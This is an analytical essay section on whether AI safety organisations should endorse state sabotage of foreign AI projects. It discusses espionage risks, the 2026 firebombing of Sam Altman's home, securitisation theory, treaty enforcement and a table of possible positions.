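Foreign intelligence services may also take more interest in organisations that help to plan sabotage. They already have reasons to watch AI companies. In 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported that hackers had sent malicious emails to American AI experts, and OpenAI said that a group it suspected of being based in China had targeted its staff. No evidence links these attacks to anyone's views on sabotage. But an institute that advised officials on red lines or likely targets would hold new secrets worth stealing, and few small non-profits could keep out a determined intelligence agency.

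The danger could extend beyond stolen files to people's lives. The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme included the killing of scientists. If states came to regard frontier AI projects as fair targets, safety researchers at AI companies would share the risk because they work alongside the people who train the models. Governments would bear most of the responsibility for any attacks, but safety groups that had endorsed sabotage would have made the attacks look more respectable.

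Supporters might accept these risks in return for influence over how governments use the capability, but that influence could be brief. In June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck urged the US government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki two months later. More recently, Anthropic raised safety concerns and lost its contract with the Department of Defense, and OpenAI soon made its own deal with the department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). If the department can replace a leading AI company that easily, it can also do without a think tank's advice, and officials could keep citing the think tank's endorsement after they had stopped listening to it.

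### Confusion with private violence

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and arson, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). At his court appearance in July, the judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

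The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that the accused had written online about human extinction and about "warriors" who would kill for their ideas. He had also posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server and received a warning for one of them. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said he had no role in the group and called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for". Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

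Safety groups had faced a similar problem the previous November. According to WIRED, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after a reported threat from a man formerly associated with the campaign group Stop AI. Stop AI said it had expelled him after he assaulted another member, and that it had warned the police and the major AI companies. PauseAI US said its volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law. It also turns away protest signs with images of blood.

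The groups still came under suspicion despite these statements. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, described them as "facing questions" after the attack on Altman's home. PauseAI complained that a handful of commentators were using the attack to portray the whole movement as extremist. In *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Duffy (2026) quotes the sociologist Doug McAdam as saying it is "not unusual" for movements like this to produce a radical flank. Axios found no clear trend of AI-related violence as of April.

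Endorsing state sabotage could add to the confusion, but nothing published so far suggests that proposals for it influenced the accused. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, is more concerned about apocalyptic language, much of it from AI executives. If she is right, keeping quiet about airstrikes would not be enough to remove the risk. A safety group would also have to be careful how it talked about extinction, which it may sincerely expect.

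Yudkowsky distinguishes legal force from violence by individuals by how predictable it is. People know what will happen if they break a law, so they can avoid the force behind it, but they can't reliably avoid an angry stranger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, makes a similar exception for law enforcement. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he says that most prominent people who fear extinction from AI have consistently condemned all violence except what the state needs to enforce the law.

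An announced strike under a treaty could meet Yudkowsky's standard, but most of the MAIM ladder could not, because nobody can avoid covert sabotage by obeying a rule that the attacker has kept vague. A reader replied to his essay that states can be capricious too, and this seems right. The force has to follow a known rule, and a government's secret operation might not.

Yudkowsky also argues that attacking one executive or company would not save anyone, because other developers would carry on. The same argument applies to a government sabotaging a single foreign project while its own companies keep racing.

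### Treating AI as a security threat

In their 1998 book *Security*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term "securitisation" for what happens when campaigners present their cause as a matter of national survival. If the audience accepts that the threat is real, it may also accept measures that it would normally reject, such as secrecy or the use of force. Buzan and his colleagues thought it was usually better to keep a problem within ordinary politics, where people can argue about the remedy.

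AIDS is a useful comparison because the UN Security Council debated it as a security issue in 2000. Stefan Elbe argued in 2006 that treating the disease this way could bring political attention and money, but might also shift the response from civil society towards armies and intelligence agencies, and make people with HIV look like a threat. AI safety groups face a similar trade-off. They might get more attention from ministers, but foreign researchers could come under suspicion and secret agencies could take over decisions that scientists now discuss openly.

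Governments are already coming to treat AI as a security matter without much help from safety groups. Jinghan Zeng argued in 2021 that China's leaders had presented AI this way to mobilise local governments, companies and the public. One Western safety group's endorsement of sabotage would therefore change little in Washington or Beijing, but it could still do a lot of damage to the group's reputation.

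### The case for endorsing it anyway

Security officials have to plan for rivals who refuse to cooperate. A safety group that ruled out force from the start might seem to have no answer to that problem, while officials might listen to a group that seriously considered using force, including on other matters. *Superintelligence Strategy* drew detailed replies from RAND and other institutes, which is modest evidence of influence, though Schmidt's name probably helped.

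Groups involved in the planning could also press for limits. For example, they could ask officials not to disrupt hospitals' power supplies, or to warn a developer before it deployed a secretly damaged model. Outsiders could make the same demands in public, but they might not learn about an operation until it was over.

Honesty is the best reason to discuss force openly. Yudkowsky says he mentioned airstrikes partly because some treaties are never enforced, and an AI treaty would have to be. He also thinks wars can start when one side fails to foresee what the other will do. If North Korea built an illegal data centre, he would want the United States and China to say plainly that they would destroy the site unless North Korea shut it down. This supports being frank about how a treaty would work, but not endorsing secret sabotage without one.

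The public's reaction is hard to predict because no published poll appears to have asked about attacks on foreign AI projects. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. But people may want to slow AI down without wanting to attack anyone. In a CNN poll taken after the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, 56% of Americans disapproved of the strikes, and China could retaliate much more forcefully than Iran.

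### Positions in between

| Position | What a safety group gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse a national sabotage capability | A hearing from officials who want one | Its claim to neutrality, and probably some allies |
| Analyse sabotage without recommending it | Freedom to publish doubts as well as benefits | A simple message that survives headlines |
| Support force only under a treaty | An honest answer about enforcement, and one rule for every country | Pacifist support, and any forcible answer to a reckless project before the treaty exists |
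| Support only measures the owner accepts, such as inspections | The easiest position to defend in Beijing | A last resort against a state that refuses |
| Reject all state sabotage | Consistency with a strict commitment to nonviolence | A say in how governments plan it |

Researchers do best to analyse sabotage without advocating it, but their whole organisation has to do the same. The Center for AI Safety's experience shows how easily a sister organisation can turn an analysis into a campaign. The reaction to CNAS suggests that the press will drop the caveats from even a cautious recommendation.

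People who think extinction is likely and want the same limits for their own country could consistently support force only under a treaty. They would also need to say what they oppose before a treaty exists, or officials could cite them in support of building the weapons first and negotiating later. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that this gives up the leverage needed to get a treaty.

Some safety groups could take more extreme positions in the hope of making the others look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea in 2022 in two experiments on animal-rights and climate campaigns. A radical faction increased support for a moderate one through its radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not through its radical demands. A call for state sabotage is a demand, so safety groups that keep their distance from it shouldn't expect to benefit.
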